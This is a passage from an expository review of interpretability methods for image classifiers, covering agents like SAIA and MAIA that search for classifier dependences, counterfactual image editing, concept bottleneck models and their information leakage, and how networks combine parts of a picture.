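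In one run, the agent concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. The conference poster by Li and colleagues shows some of the test images. Three bears in educational settings scored 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41, and three bears elsewhere scored 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44. The bears in educational settings scored higher on average, but one of them scored lower than all three bears elsewhere.

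The agent then compared the images again. Bears that a child was playing with scored highest, while classrooms without people scored only moderately. Children and classrooms often appear together, but the empty classrooms helped separate their effects, so the next round could test the effect of a child interacting with the bear. The benchmark includes four teddy bear detectors, each of which prefers one group: women, men, young people or old people. If this was the detector that prefers young people, the agent's second guess was much closer to the truth.

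### Detectors with a planted dependence

To check the agent's answers, Li and colleagues needed models whose dependences they already knew. They built each one from two existing networks, without any new training. An object detector looks for the object and gives it a score O. A trait detector then checks for the planted trait, for example by comparing the image with the words "a red bus". The final score is

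O, if the trait is present

(1 − α) × O, if the trait is absent

If there is no object, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.1.

Suppose a bird detector depends on beaches, and O is 0.8. A bird on a beach scores 0.8. A bird in a forest scores 0.4 if α is 0.5, but only 0.08 if α is 0.9, which is no higher than an image without a bird might score.

The paper is inconsistent about α. Its main text describes multiplying the score by α, so a larger α would mean weaker dependence, but it also describes larger values as stronger. The appendix labels α = 1 "no discount" but then describes accuracy collapsing as α rises above 0.5. The poster gives the formula with 1 − α, which fits the statement that larger values mean stronger dependence.

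The appendix lists 18 kinds of dependence:

- the gender or age of a person in the image (women, men, young or old)
- the object's colour (red, green, blue, black or white)
- its material (wood or ceramic)
- its setting (kitchen, living room, office, wilderness, city or beach)
- its state, such as an open umbrella or a vase with flowers in it

None of the 18 is a count. Colour is well covered, with 25 detectors that each prefer one of five objects in one of five colours. Another 30 detectors, such as an apron detector that prefers men, reverse a stereotype.

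These detectors are a simpler test than most real classifiers would be, because each has one planted trait that multiplies the score by a fixed amount, while a trained network may combine many traits. The planted answer is also only as reliable as the network that detects the trait. If that network mistakes an orange bus for a red one, the "red bus" detector will respond to orange buses too.

### How well the agent does

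The main measure is the predictiveness score. For each description of how the model depends on a trait, a program generates ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, then counts how many score as predicted. If eight of the first ten and seven of the second ten do, the predictiveness score is 15/20, or 0.75.

SAIA's average score rose over the rounds and approached that of the true descriptions. It ended well above that of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. SAIA also beat the best of ten such agents, so the gain doesn't come only from more attempts. Weaker dependences took more rounds to find, and scores were lower for the detectors that reverse a stereotype.

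The predictiveness score rises over the rounds partly because it is almost the same test that SAIA uses to decide whether to continue. In a second, more independent measure, GPT-4 compared two candidate descriptions with the true one and chose the candidate closer in meaning. With α at 0.9, it chose SAIA's description over those of the three competing methods in only 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

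Li and colleagues also built ten detectors that each depended on two traits. Five gave a full score only when both traits were present, as with a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA found both traits in four of these, and the MAIA-style agent found both in none. For the other five, either trait was enough. SAIA found both traits in one of these, one trait in another, and neither in the other three.

The researchers suggest that the agent stops once it has found one trait, but this can't explain the three cases in which it found neither. Another likely cause is that either trait is enough on its own to produce a high score. If a bench detector gives high scores to benches that are wooden or on a beach, changing a wooden beach bench to metal doesn't alter the score, and neither does moving it to a park. Each trait looks irrelevant when tested alone. SAIA concluded that this detector preferred traditional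 park benches with backrests in natural settings. Sharma's aircraft classifier may have had the same problem, since switching off one feature at a time changed none of its decisions.

### Teachers, scientists and pedestrians

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, an object detector for driving scenes. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". According to SAIA, CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, while YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and on rear and 45-degree views to detect people on bikes.

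The researchers checked these conclusions on real photographs with and without the reported traits. These are the average scores.

| | Generated, with trait | Generated, without | Real, with trait | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP: scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP: wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8: biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
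| YOLOv8: pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All the differences are in the predicted direction. The difference for real pedestrians is large, which would be worrying in a car that had to detect someone crossing where there was no crosswalk. But the scores with and without the traits came from different photographs, which may also differ in distance, lighting or how much of the person is visible. SAIA's full description of the pedestrian case combined side views, walking and urban crossings, so the scores don't show how much the crosswalk mattered by itself. Removing the crosswalk from a photograph without changing the person would be a better test.

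The small differences for CLIP are also hard to interpret because the predicted class depends on how the scores for competing phrases compare. If "a picture of a student" scored 0.24 with or without a classroom, a drop in the teacher score from 0.25 to 0.23 would change the answer from teacher to student. If "student" scored 0.15, the same drop would not change the answer. Li and colleagues do not report how often the classifier's answer changed.

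### Choosing features that ignore the background

MAIA can also study a single unit inside a network. In one experiment, it added antelope horns to an image of a horse and measured the unit's activation. Rott Shaham and colleagues used this ability to make a classifier rely less on backgrounds.

The classifier, a ResNet-18, had learned four dog breeds from synthetic pictures in which each breed usually appeared against one type of background. It was 73.1% accurate on test pictures that paired breeds and backgrounds differently. The researchers used a statistical method to pick 50 informative units from the last layer. MAIA then ran experiments on each and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new classifying layer trained on just those 22 units was 83.7% accurate.

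Using fewer units doesn't explain the gain, because the statistical method's best 22 gave 75.7% and 22 chosen at random gave 70.5%. The statistical method's best 22 gave 86.5% when it could use data in which breeds and backgrounds were balanced, and MAIA came close to that without such data. This is good evidence that MAIA's experiments identified something real about the units, although the result covers only one network and one artificial dataset.

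*AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA agent up to 25 rounds of experiments to label each visual feature, including those from sparse autoencoders.

### Edited captions and retrieved photographs

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) searches for traits without an agent that revises its guesses. It starts from a real photograph. One model writes a caption for the photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption, such as the background or an adjective. An image editor then changes the photograph to match. In one example, replacing green leaves with orange ones changed a classifier's answer from "howler monkey", with 98% confidence, to "gorilla", with 75%. Such changes of background colour moved the probability of "howler monkey" by 40 percentage points on average.

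In another example, the editor changed a child's silver swimming cap to yellow. ResNet-50's probability for "bathing cap" fell from about 95% to 36%, but that label was still its top prediction.

The researchers tested classifiers on photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which networks are known to rely heavily on context. As a control, they also ran the photographs through the image editor without changing the captions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

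| | Original | Redrawn, same caption | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| Vision transformer | 85.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 48.3 |

Redrawing the photographs made almost no difference to accuracy, so the losses come from the edits. But the edits may have made unintended changes that caused some of these losses. Fifteen people examined 50 of the edited images and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95%. Since accuracy fell by only 4 to 8 points, the other 5% could account for a good part of the loss.

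*Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà et al., 2025) uses a language model to suggest traits that might affect recognition of each class, then retrieves 20 real photographs for each combination of class and trait instead of generating images. A trait's score is the classifier's accuracy on photographs with that trait minus its average accuracy on photographs with the alternatives. If a classifier recognises 90% of rectangular birdhouses, 70% of cylindrical ones and 50% of spherical ones, the score for "spherical" is 0.5 − (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = −0.3. In the experiments, a vision transformer did recognise rectangular birdhouses better than spherical ones, and a ResNet-50 recognised minibuses better by day than at night.

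Retrieval uses real photographs, but their traits may again be correlated. Spherical birdhouses, for example, may also be smaller or hang in darker places. The search can also return the wrong pictures. When the researchers tested it on faces with particular combinations of traits, it found as few as about 40% of the faces it should have.

On a dataset of faces, the method found 11% to 12% of the known dependences and got the direction wrong for another 7% to 8%. On ImageNet, it found 8% to 11% and got the direction wrong for about as many, so the direction it gave was no better than chance. Some of these errors may come from the automatic matching between the traits it proposed and the dataset's labels. An earlier method that needs labelled pictures found even fewer, at most 5% on either dataset.

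### Edits that change too much

An agent's conclusions also depend on the tools it uses to edit and generate images. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that their editing tool sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one, or changed too much of the picture. Their image generator had trouble with requests such as a flagpole without a flag. In LANCE, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also made the person look muscular and male. Another edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in an image labelled "space bar", which removed the object the classifier was meant to recognise.

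Li and colleagues tested how well SAIA handles bad images. When they replaced half of its requests to the generator with blank text, the agent detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials. They also studied a tie detector that relies on the presence of men. The generator almost always draws a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie", so its default images can't show whether the detector is responding to the tie or the man. SAIA still found the dependence when the researchers controlled how often the generator drew men, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men.

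An image that ignores the edit request is fairly easy to notice, but detecting a subtler side effect, such as a shift in lighting, requires a control edit. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proposes PEEL, a method that compares the effect of editing each suspected trait with that of a placebo edit of the same type. For example, if replacing the lake behind a bird with a forest changes the score, the control replaces the lake with another lake. A trait counts as one the model relies on only if editing it moves the logit significantly more than the placebo does.

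PEEL then trains the classifier on the edited images so that it stops relying on the trait. *BiasEdit* (2026) also makes training images this way, for example by turning a young woman into a young man when a classifier associates youth with women.

Such training can make some decisions worse, as Alavi shows with a simple additive model. Suppose a bird's shape adds 1 to the correct class's score, the background adds 1.5, and the bird's colour wrongly subtracts 2. The total is 0.5, and the classifier is right. If training removes the classifier's reliance on the background, the total falls to −1 and the classifier is wrong, because the background had been compensating for the misleading colour. An agent that finds the background but misses the colour can therefore make the classifier worse on some pictures.

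Bad edits are also riskier in training than in testing. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single edit that had changed the true class, among 1,000 examples of otherwise perfect data, reduced accuracy on the hardest group of examples to zero. On real image datasets, PEEL with generated edits beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but did less well than with exact edits.

### Traits that nobody suggests

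Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that a trait MAIA fails to find may still matter. An agent can only test what its language model proposes, and the instructions influence those proposals. SAIA's instructions mention settings, people's age and gender, lighting, camera angle and accidental associations. The two worked examples in the instructions are a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on beaches. Colour and setting are also among the dependences planted in the benchmark, so SAIA may be worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of traits than its benchmark results suggest.

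LANCE has no category of edit for the number of parts, and the traits that Classifier-to-Bias shows for minibuses and birdhouses include colour, size and shape but no counts. SAIA instructs its agent to ask the image editor for replacements rather than removals, because editors handle removal badly. This makes counts harder to test, since the most direct way to check whether a classifier relies on the number of wheels is to remove one.

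Researchers could add a model that relies on a count to the benchmark, such as a chair detector that gives a full score only to chairs with three legs. The agent would then need an image generator that reliably draws the requested number of legs, and an accurate way to count the legs in each test image. Vision-language models often fail at this counting task.

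## Classifying by a list of named traits, and what is lost

If a classifier can use only traits from a known list, nobody has to search for the traits behind its decisions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model scores a picture on each named trait, such as "black wing", and then chooses the class from those scores alone. A person can change a score and see whether the class changes, without editing the picture or looking for the right direction inside the network.

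### From picture to traits to class

The model has two parts, g and f:

predicted class = f(g(x))

Here g turns the picture x into a list of trait scores, and f turns the scores into a class. Suppose f computes the logit for blue jay minus the logit for Clark's nutcracker as 3b + 2c − 2.5, where b is the score for blue feathers and c the score for a crest, each from 0 to 1. For a jay photographed in deep shade, g returns b = 0.2 and c = 0.6. The difference is −0.7, so the model classifies the bird as a nutcracker. If someone who can see the blue sets b to 1, the difference rises to 1.7 and the class changes to blue jay.

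For the 200 species in CUB, Koh and colleagues started from 312 traits that crowdworkers, who were not bird experts, had labelled inconsistently. One person's red belly was another's reddish-brown one. They therefore gave all birds of a species the majority's label, and kept the 112 traits that at least ten species had. In their model g was a convolutional network and f a single linear layer, and they trained the two parts in three ways:

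- **Independent.** g learns to predict traits from pictures, and f learns to predict species from the true traits.
- **Sequential.** g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, mistakes included.
- **Joint.** Both learn together by minimising the error on species plus λ times the error on traits.

| Model | Species correct | Traits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
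| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary classifier | 82.5% | 90.7% (with probes) |

Classifying from the list of traits lowered performance by 2.4 to 6.8 points. It did not lower performance on a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten traits such as bone spurs. Doctors define those grades largely by the same traits.

The list also made the classifier less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary classifier was then right 37% of the time and the joint model 52%. Many species share each trait, so the trait appears against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to associate it with one of them.

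### Correcting the traits

To estimate how much a human helper could improve the model's predictions, Koh and colleagues replaced its trait scores with the labelled values, one group at a time (all the wing colours together, for example). On the X-rays, correcting two traits cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On CUB, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups.

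The CUB result makes the method look better than it is, as Koh and colleagues partly acknowledge. The corrections came from the list of traits for the species, not from the individual bird, so each one revealed some information about the correct species. In practice, a person making corrections would have only the photograph and could misread it.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested such models as aids to human decisions. In the bird study, 342 people each sorted ten photographs into two species of sparrow. The model classified the birds by six traits, such as a striped chest, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on eight of the ten.

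| Help from the model | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Predicted species | 79% |
| Species and traits | 82% |
| Species and traits that people could edit | 83% |

Seeing the traits was significantly better than no help, but not significantly better than seeing the predicted species alone. The model by itself would have scored 80%, and even the best-supported people barely beat that score.

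About a third of the people who could edit the traits never did. Those who did scored 86%, significantly better than the 79%, but they may have been the more careful participants. People changed 33% of the traits that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. In a companion study on fraudulent emails, where traits such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, editing didn't improve accuracy.

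### How many traits it takes

A list of 112 traits is long for a person to check. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, measured how accuracy depends on list length. They asked the language model GPT-3 for descriptions that distinguish the classes, used CLIP to score how well each description matched a photograph, and trained a linear layer to choose the class from those scores. A search procedure picked the most useful descriptions for each list length.

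| Traits in the list | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31.7% |
| 16 | 48.6% |
| 32 | 60.3% |
| 64 | 64.3% |
| 312 | 65.2% |

Eight yes-or-no traits could separate 256 species, but real species don't divide so neatly and CLIP's matches are noisy. Adding traits beyond 64 barely improves accuracy. The choice of traits matters a lot in short lists, since eight descriptions drawn at random from the same pool gave only 7% accuracy.

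Yan and colleagues then replaced the descriptions with random English words. Lists of 512 random words worked as well as GPT-3's descriptions, and lists of 256 did only slightly worse. The random words did much worse only when the list was short, such as 64 words.

The version of CLIP in the study represents a picture as 512 numbers, and random phrases correspond to directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Measuring a picture along 512 such directions preserves almost all the information in CLIP's representation, whatever the phrases mean. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions, so long lists of them lost information, but short lists of them beat short lists of random words.

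So a long list of sensible names and a high accuracy are no evidence that the names describe what the classifier uses. With 32 traits, the names probably matter, but they don't have to be closely related to the classes. Descriptions that GPT-3 wrote for ImageNet's classes worked as well on CUB as those written for CUB's birds, though ImageNet also contains many birds.

### Five features per class

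Another way to shorten the list is to not choose the names beforehand. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) started with a ResNet-50 with 2,048 learned features. They trained it with an added penalty that pushes the features to respond to different places in the picture, then selected 50 features and allowed each class to use about five of them. Finally, they trained the rest of the network a little more so the features could adapt.

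The five-feature model was 84.0% accurate on CUB and 72.8% on ImageNet, compared with 86.6% and 76.1% for the ordinary network. A joint concept bottleneck model with 112 traits reached 76.8% on CUB with the same kind of network. With Inception-v3, the network Koh and colleagues used, the bottleneck model did better (80.1%, compared with 78.3% for the five-feature model), so neither approach is clearly more accurate.

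A person can follow five features, but has to work out afterwards what they mean. Norrenbrock and colleagues could match several of the 50 features to labelled bird traits. The others may be mixtures that have no name, and the network could encode more in each feature when it has fewer of them.

### Rewriting the rule

Correcting a trait score changes the decision for one picture. Changing the rule changes it for every picture, as replacing 6y − 3 with 6y − 6 did for the lemons. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, found a way to do this in ordinary classifiers, which have no list of traits. One of their examples is a network that recognises cars but fails when the wheels are made of wood. The edit goes like this:

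1. Take a photograph of a car and make a copy in which the wheels look wooden.
2. Choose a layer of the network. Run the copy and record the activations k that enter the layer at the position of a wheel.
3. Run the original and record the activations v that leave the layer at the same position.
4. Change the layer's weights W as little as possible so that k now produces v.

For a simple layer, the last step is to find new weights W′ such that W′k = v. Suppose one unit detects wheels from two inputs, one for a round tyre and one for wood grain, with weights 1 and 0. An ordinary wheel enters as (2, 0) and gives 2, but a wooden wheel enters as (0.5, 2) and gives only 0.5. Raising the second weight to 0.75 makes the wooden wheel give 2 as well, without changing the result for the ordinary wheel. But a wooden table, which enters as (0, 2), now gives 1.5, three-quarters of the output for a wheel.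 The real method limits such side effects by choosing the change that least affects other typical inputs.

Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit on many combinations of object and material. An edit made with three example pictures from one class, such as cars, often removed a fifth or more of the errors in other classes, such as scooters. Ordinary further training on the same pictures corrected errors in the original class, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed. This is good evidence that the edit changed how the network processes the trait, not just its answers for one class.

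Most of those tests used artificially altered pictures, but a smaller one used real photographs of vehicles on snowy roads. Editing the network with a single doctored picture of a police van reduced its errors on several other kinds of vehicle. After the edit, the network misclassified only three more of the 246 ordinary test pictures that contained snow.

The edit is meant to keep the class the same when the wheels change from rubber to wood, whereas a counterfactual image is meant to change the class. Whether the edit is an improvement depends on the classes, since telling carts from cars might depend on what the wheels are made of. Someone also has to know which rule is wrong before editing it. To find candidates, the researchers altered one thing at a time across a whole dataset. Changing the grass lowered accuracy on croquet balls by 25% and made no difference for collies.

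### Hidden information in trait scores

A concept bottleneck is appealing because the class depends only on the named traits, but a trait's score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a model scores "blue feathers" at 0.95 for blue jays and 0.80 for indigo buntings. Both scores correctly indicate blue feathers. If f computes the jay logit minus the bunting logit as 20b − 17.5, where b is the score, the difference is 1.5 for jays and −1.5 for buntings, so the model separates two blue birds by their blueness score. If someone sets both scores to 1 to correct them, the difference rises to 2.5 for both, and the model classifies every bunting as a jay.

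Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found a case nearly as stark. They trained two models of the same design on computer-drawn shapes, with different values of λ. Both predicted the traits and the classes with an accuracy of 1.000. The researchers then replaced the trait scores with the true values. One model lost no accuracy, but the other ended up 67 points below the accuracy that the same kind of f reaches when it learns from true traits. The predicted traits were already right, so the replacement only removed the fractions in the scores, which the second model had been using to predict the class.

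They measure this leakage by comparing how much the learned score and the true trait reveal about the class:

leakage = I(score, class) / H(class) − I(true trait, class) / H(class)

H is the uncertainty about the class in bits, and I is how much of it disappears once the score or trait is known. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose there are four equally common species, two of them blue. H is then 2 bits, and knowing whether a bird is blue removes 1 bit, or half the uncertainty. If the score takes a different value for each species, it removes both bits, so the leakage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For models trained on CUB, this measure correlated at 0.72 with the accuracy lost when the researchers put in the true traits.

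Leakage grows when training puts little weight on the traits. Koh and colleagues' joint model for CUB gave them a weight (λ) of only 0.01, so some of its four-point lead over the independent model may come from leakage. They also saw a sign of leakage in an X-ray model with the same λ, where correcting the traits made the grades slightly worse.

The labels may contribute too. In these experiments, every bird of a species has the same labels, so a bird photographed from behind can still be labelled as having a striped breast. A network can get that label right only by recognising the species some other way and inferring the stripes, although it was meant to infer the species from the traits. (Vision-language models seem to do much the same when they recognise a dog and report four legs.) Such labels might help explain why Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*,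 could not match the learned traits to anything meaningful in the pictures.

Rounding every trait score to 0 or 1 and training the two parts separately prevents leakage by construction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a less restrictive fix that also requires, during training, that the model's internal value for a trait be predictable from that trait. The value can then carry less other information.

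*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign. According to the paper, real lists of traits are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model often needs some extra information, and the evidence that leakage harms interpretability is often inconclusive. The paper also argues that training can encourage benign leakage while still letting people usefully correct the traits.

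That position is reasonable for someone who mainly wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but less so for someone who wants to know *why* the class changed. If the score for blue feathers also encodes the shape of the head, then getting a nutcracker after lowering that score does not show that the classifier relied on blue. A good response to corrections does not rule out this kind of leakage. Parisini and colleagues report that in concept embedding models, which represent each trait by a list of numbers instead of one, the models with more leakage can respond *better* to corrections.

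### What the list leaves out

A model is pushed to leak information largely because its list of traits is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample. Its traits describe the tumour under the microscope, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the traits record.

The CUB list also has gaps. Koh and colleagues kept only traits that at least ten species share, which excluded any trait unique to one species, the kind a birdwatcher would look for first. A later extension of their model lets the network add unnamed learned features. Norrenbrock and colleagues list its accuracy on CUB as 82.3%, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary classifier, so the missing traits may account for most of the accuracy lost by using only the list. But the unnamed features bring back the original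 problem, because if they also contain information about wing colour, a person who corrects the wing colour has corrected only part of what the model uses.

Combining a list of named traits with a sparse autoencoder is an obvious idea, because the autoencoder finds features without a list. Autoencoders can also miss concepts, though. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) first tested an autoencoder alone, with 65,536 features trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet. It covered 96% of a list of 1,197 fairly simple visual concepts, but missed 27% to 45% of the concepts on two longer lists made for ImageNet, even though it had far more features than the lists had names.

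They also scored each feature on how well it matched a name and how well it steered a vision-language model. To measure steering, they gave the model a blank white picture, turned the feature up, asked it to describe the picture in one word, and compared the answer with the feature's name. Only 19% of the features were above average on both scores.

A figure as low as 19% is unsurprising, because many features must fall below an average. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17% of features would be above average on both. Since 19% is close to that, a feature that clearly matches "blue feathers" is only slightly more likely than any other to be useful for changing the output.

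As a remedy, Kulkarni and colleagues delete more than half of the features, those with the lowest combined scores, and train new ones for the missing names. Across the models they tested, features' scores for matching their names rose by 32% on average, and their scores for steering rose by 14.5%. In the one model for which they break the figures down, nearly all of the gain came from the deletions. The new named features matched their names better than the surviving old ones but steered somewhat less well. The steering tests used a vision-language model and an image generator, so they don't show whether the named features would change a classifier's decision.

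### Classes with the same list

If two classes have identical traits, f receives the same input for both and cannot distinguish them. For example, a list that includes "has wheels" but not the number of wheels could not separate bicycles from tricycles. Seven yes-or-no traits allow only 128 different lists, so with 200 equally common species, f would be right at most 64% of the time even if every trait were identified correctly.

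Koh and colleagues had this problem with the X-rays. Doctors had recorded most of the traits only for patients who reached a certain grade in at least one knee, and the dataset's users had filled in zeros for everyone else. Most knees of grade 0 and grade 1 therefore had the same list, so the researchers merged the two grades. The lists matched because of how the data had been collected, not because the grades were really alike, but a model that receives only the list cannot distinguish these knees.

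The clearest way to separate two classes with the same list of traits is to add a trait that differs between them, if anyone can name one. Graded scores also help, because two birds can both be blue but one can be bluer. Unless the labels are graded too, however, it is difficult to tell whether the scores reflect real differences in the trait or leakage. Training a joint model to separate two species with the same list rewards it for encoding the difference in the fractional scores.

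### Any of several combinations

Even a complete list of accurate traits can mislead someone who changes one trait at a time. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, studied how networks combine parts of a picture. They divided each picture into a coarse grid of patches, such as 7 by 7, and blanked or blurred some of them to find the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence in the class. A picture usually has several such sets. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted how many of the reduced sets kept at least half of the original confidence, stopping once it fell below that level.

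Vision transformers and ConvNeXt tended to be *compositional*, meaning that they add up evidence from many parts, and losing one part only lowers their confidence. Older convolutional networks tended to be *disjunctive*, meaning that any of several small combinations of patches is enough for them. In one picture of a harvester, three different small sets of patches each gave such a network between 116% and 135% of the confidence it had with the whole picture.

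Jiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to normalisation, the step that rescales activations between layers. Networks that rescale using statistics from a whole batch of training pictures were more disjunctive, and those that rescale each picture separately were more compositional. Transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network were also more disjunctive.

Both patterns can make a single trait look unimportant. A picture might show a car's wheels, windows, headlights and grille. A compositional network might give each part 1 point and answer "car" when the total is above 2.5. Removing the wheels lowers the score from 4 to 3, so the class stays the same, but the drop would be visible in the logit. A disjunctive network might answer "car" if it detects either wheels and windows or headlights and a grille. Removing the wheels would then change neither the class nor the score.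 The wheels would matter only if the headlights or the grille were already hidden.

This may partly explain why changing ten traits flipped the classifier's decision for only a quarter of StylEx's cats and dogs. It also fits Sharma's aircraft experiment, where switching off single features changed no decisions. That classifier was a ConvNeXt, so it probably adds up many small pieces of evidence.

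The evidence is limited because a patch does not correspond to a single trait; one patch of a car may contain a wheel, a shadow and part of a door. A mostly blurred picture is also unlike anything the network trained on, and some networks may classify such pictures better than others for reasons unrelated to how they combine parts.

A concept bottleneck with a linear final layer can't represent the disjunctive rule for cars. Wheels with windows and headlights with a grille would both have to score above the threshold, while wheels with headlights and windows with a grille both scored below it. But the first two scores use the same four weights as the last two, so the two pairs have the same sum, and one pair can't be above the threshold while the other is below it. For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a small network, which can represent such a rule but makes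 the final step harder to read.

For an existing network, the practical approach is to remove traits in groups. If a search like Jiang and colleagues' finds that either of two pairs of parts is enough for the network to recognise a car, the experimenter can remove one part from each pair, say the wheels and the grille, and check whether the network still classifies the image as a car.
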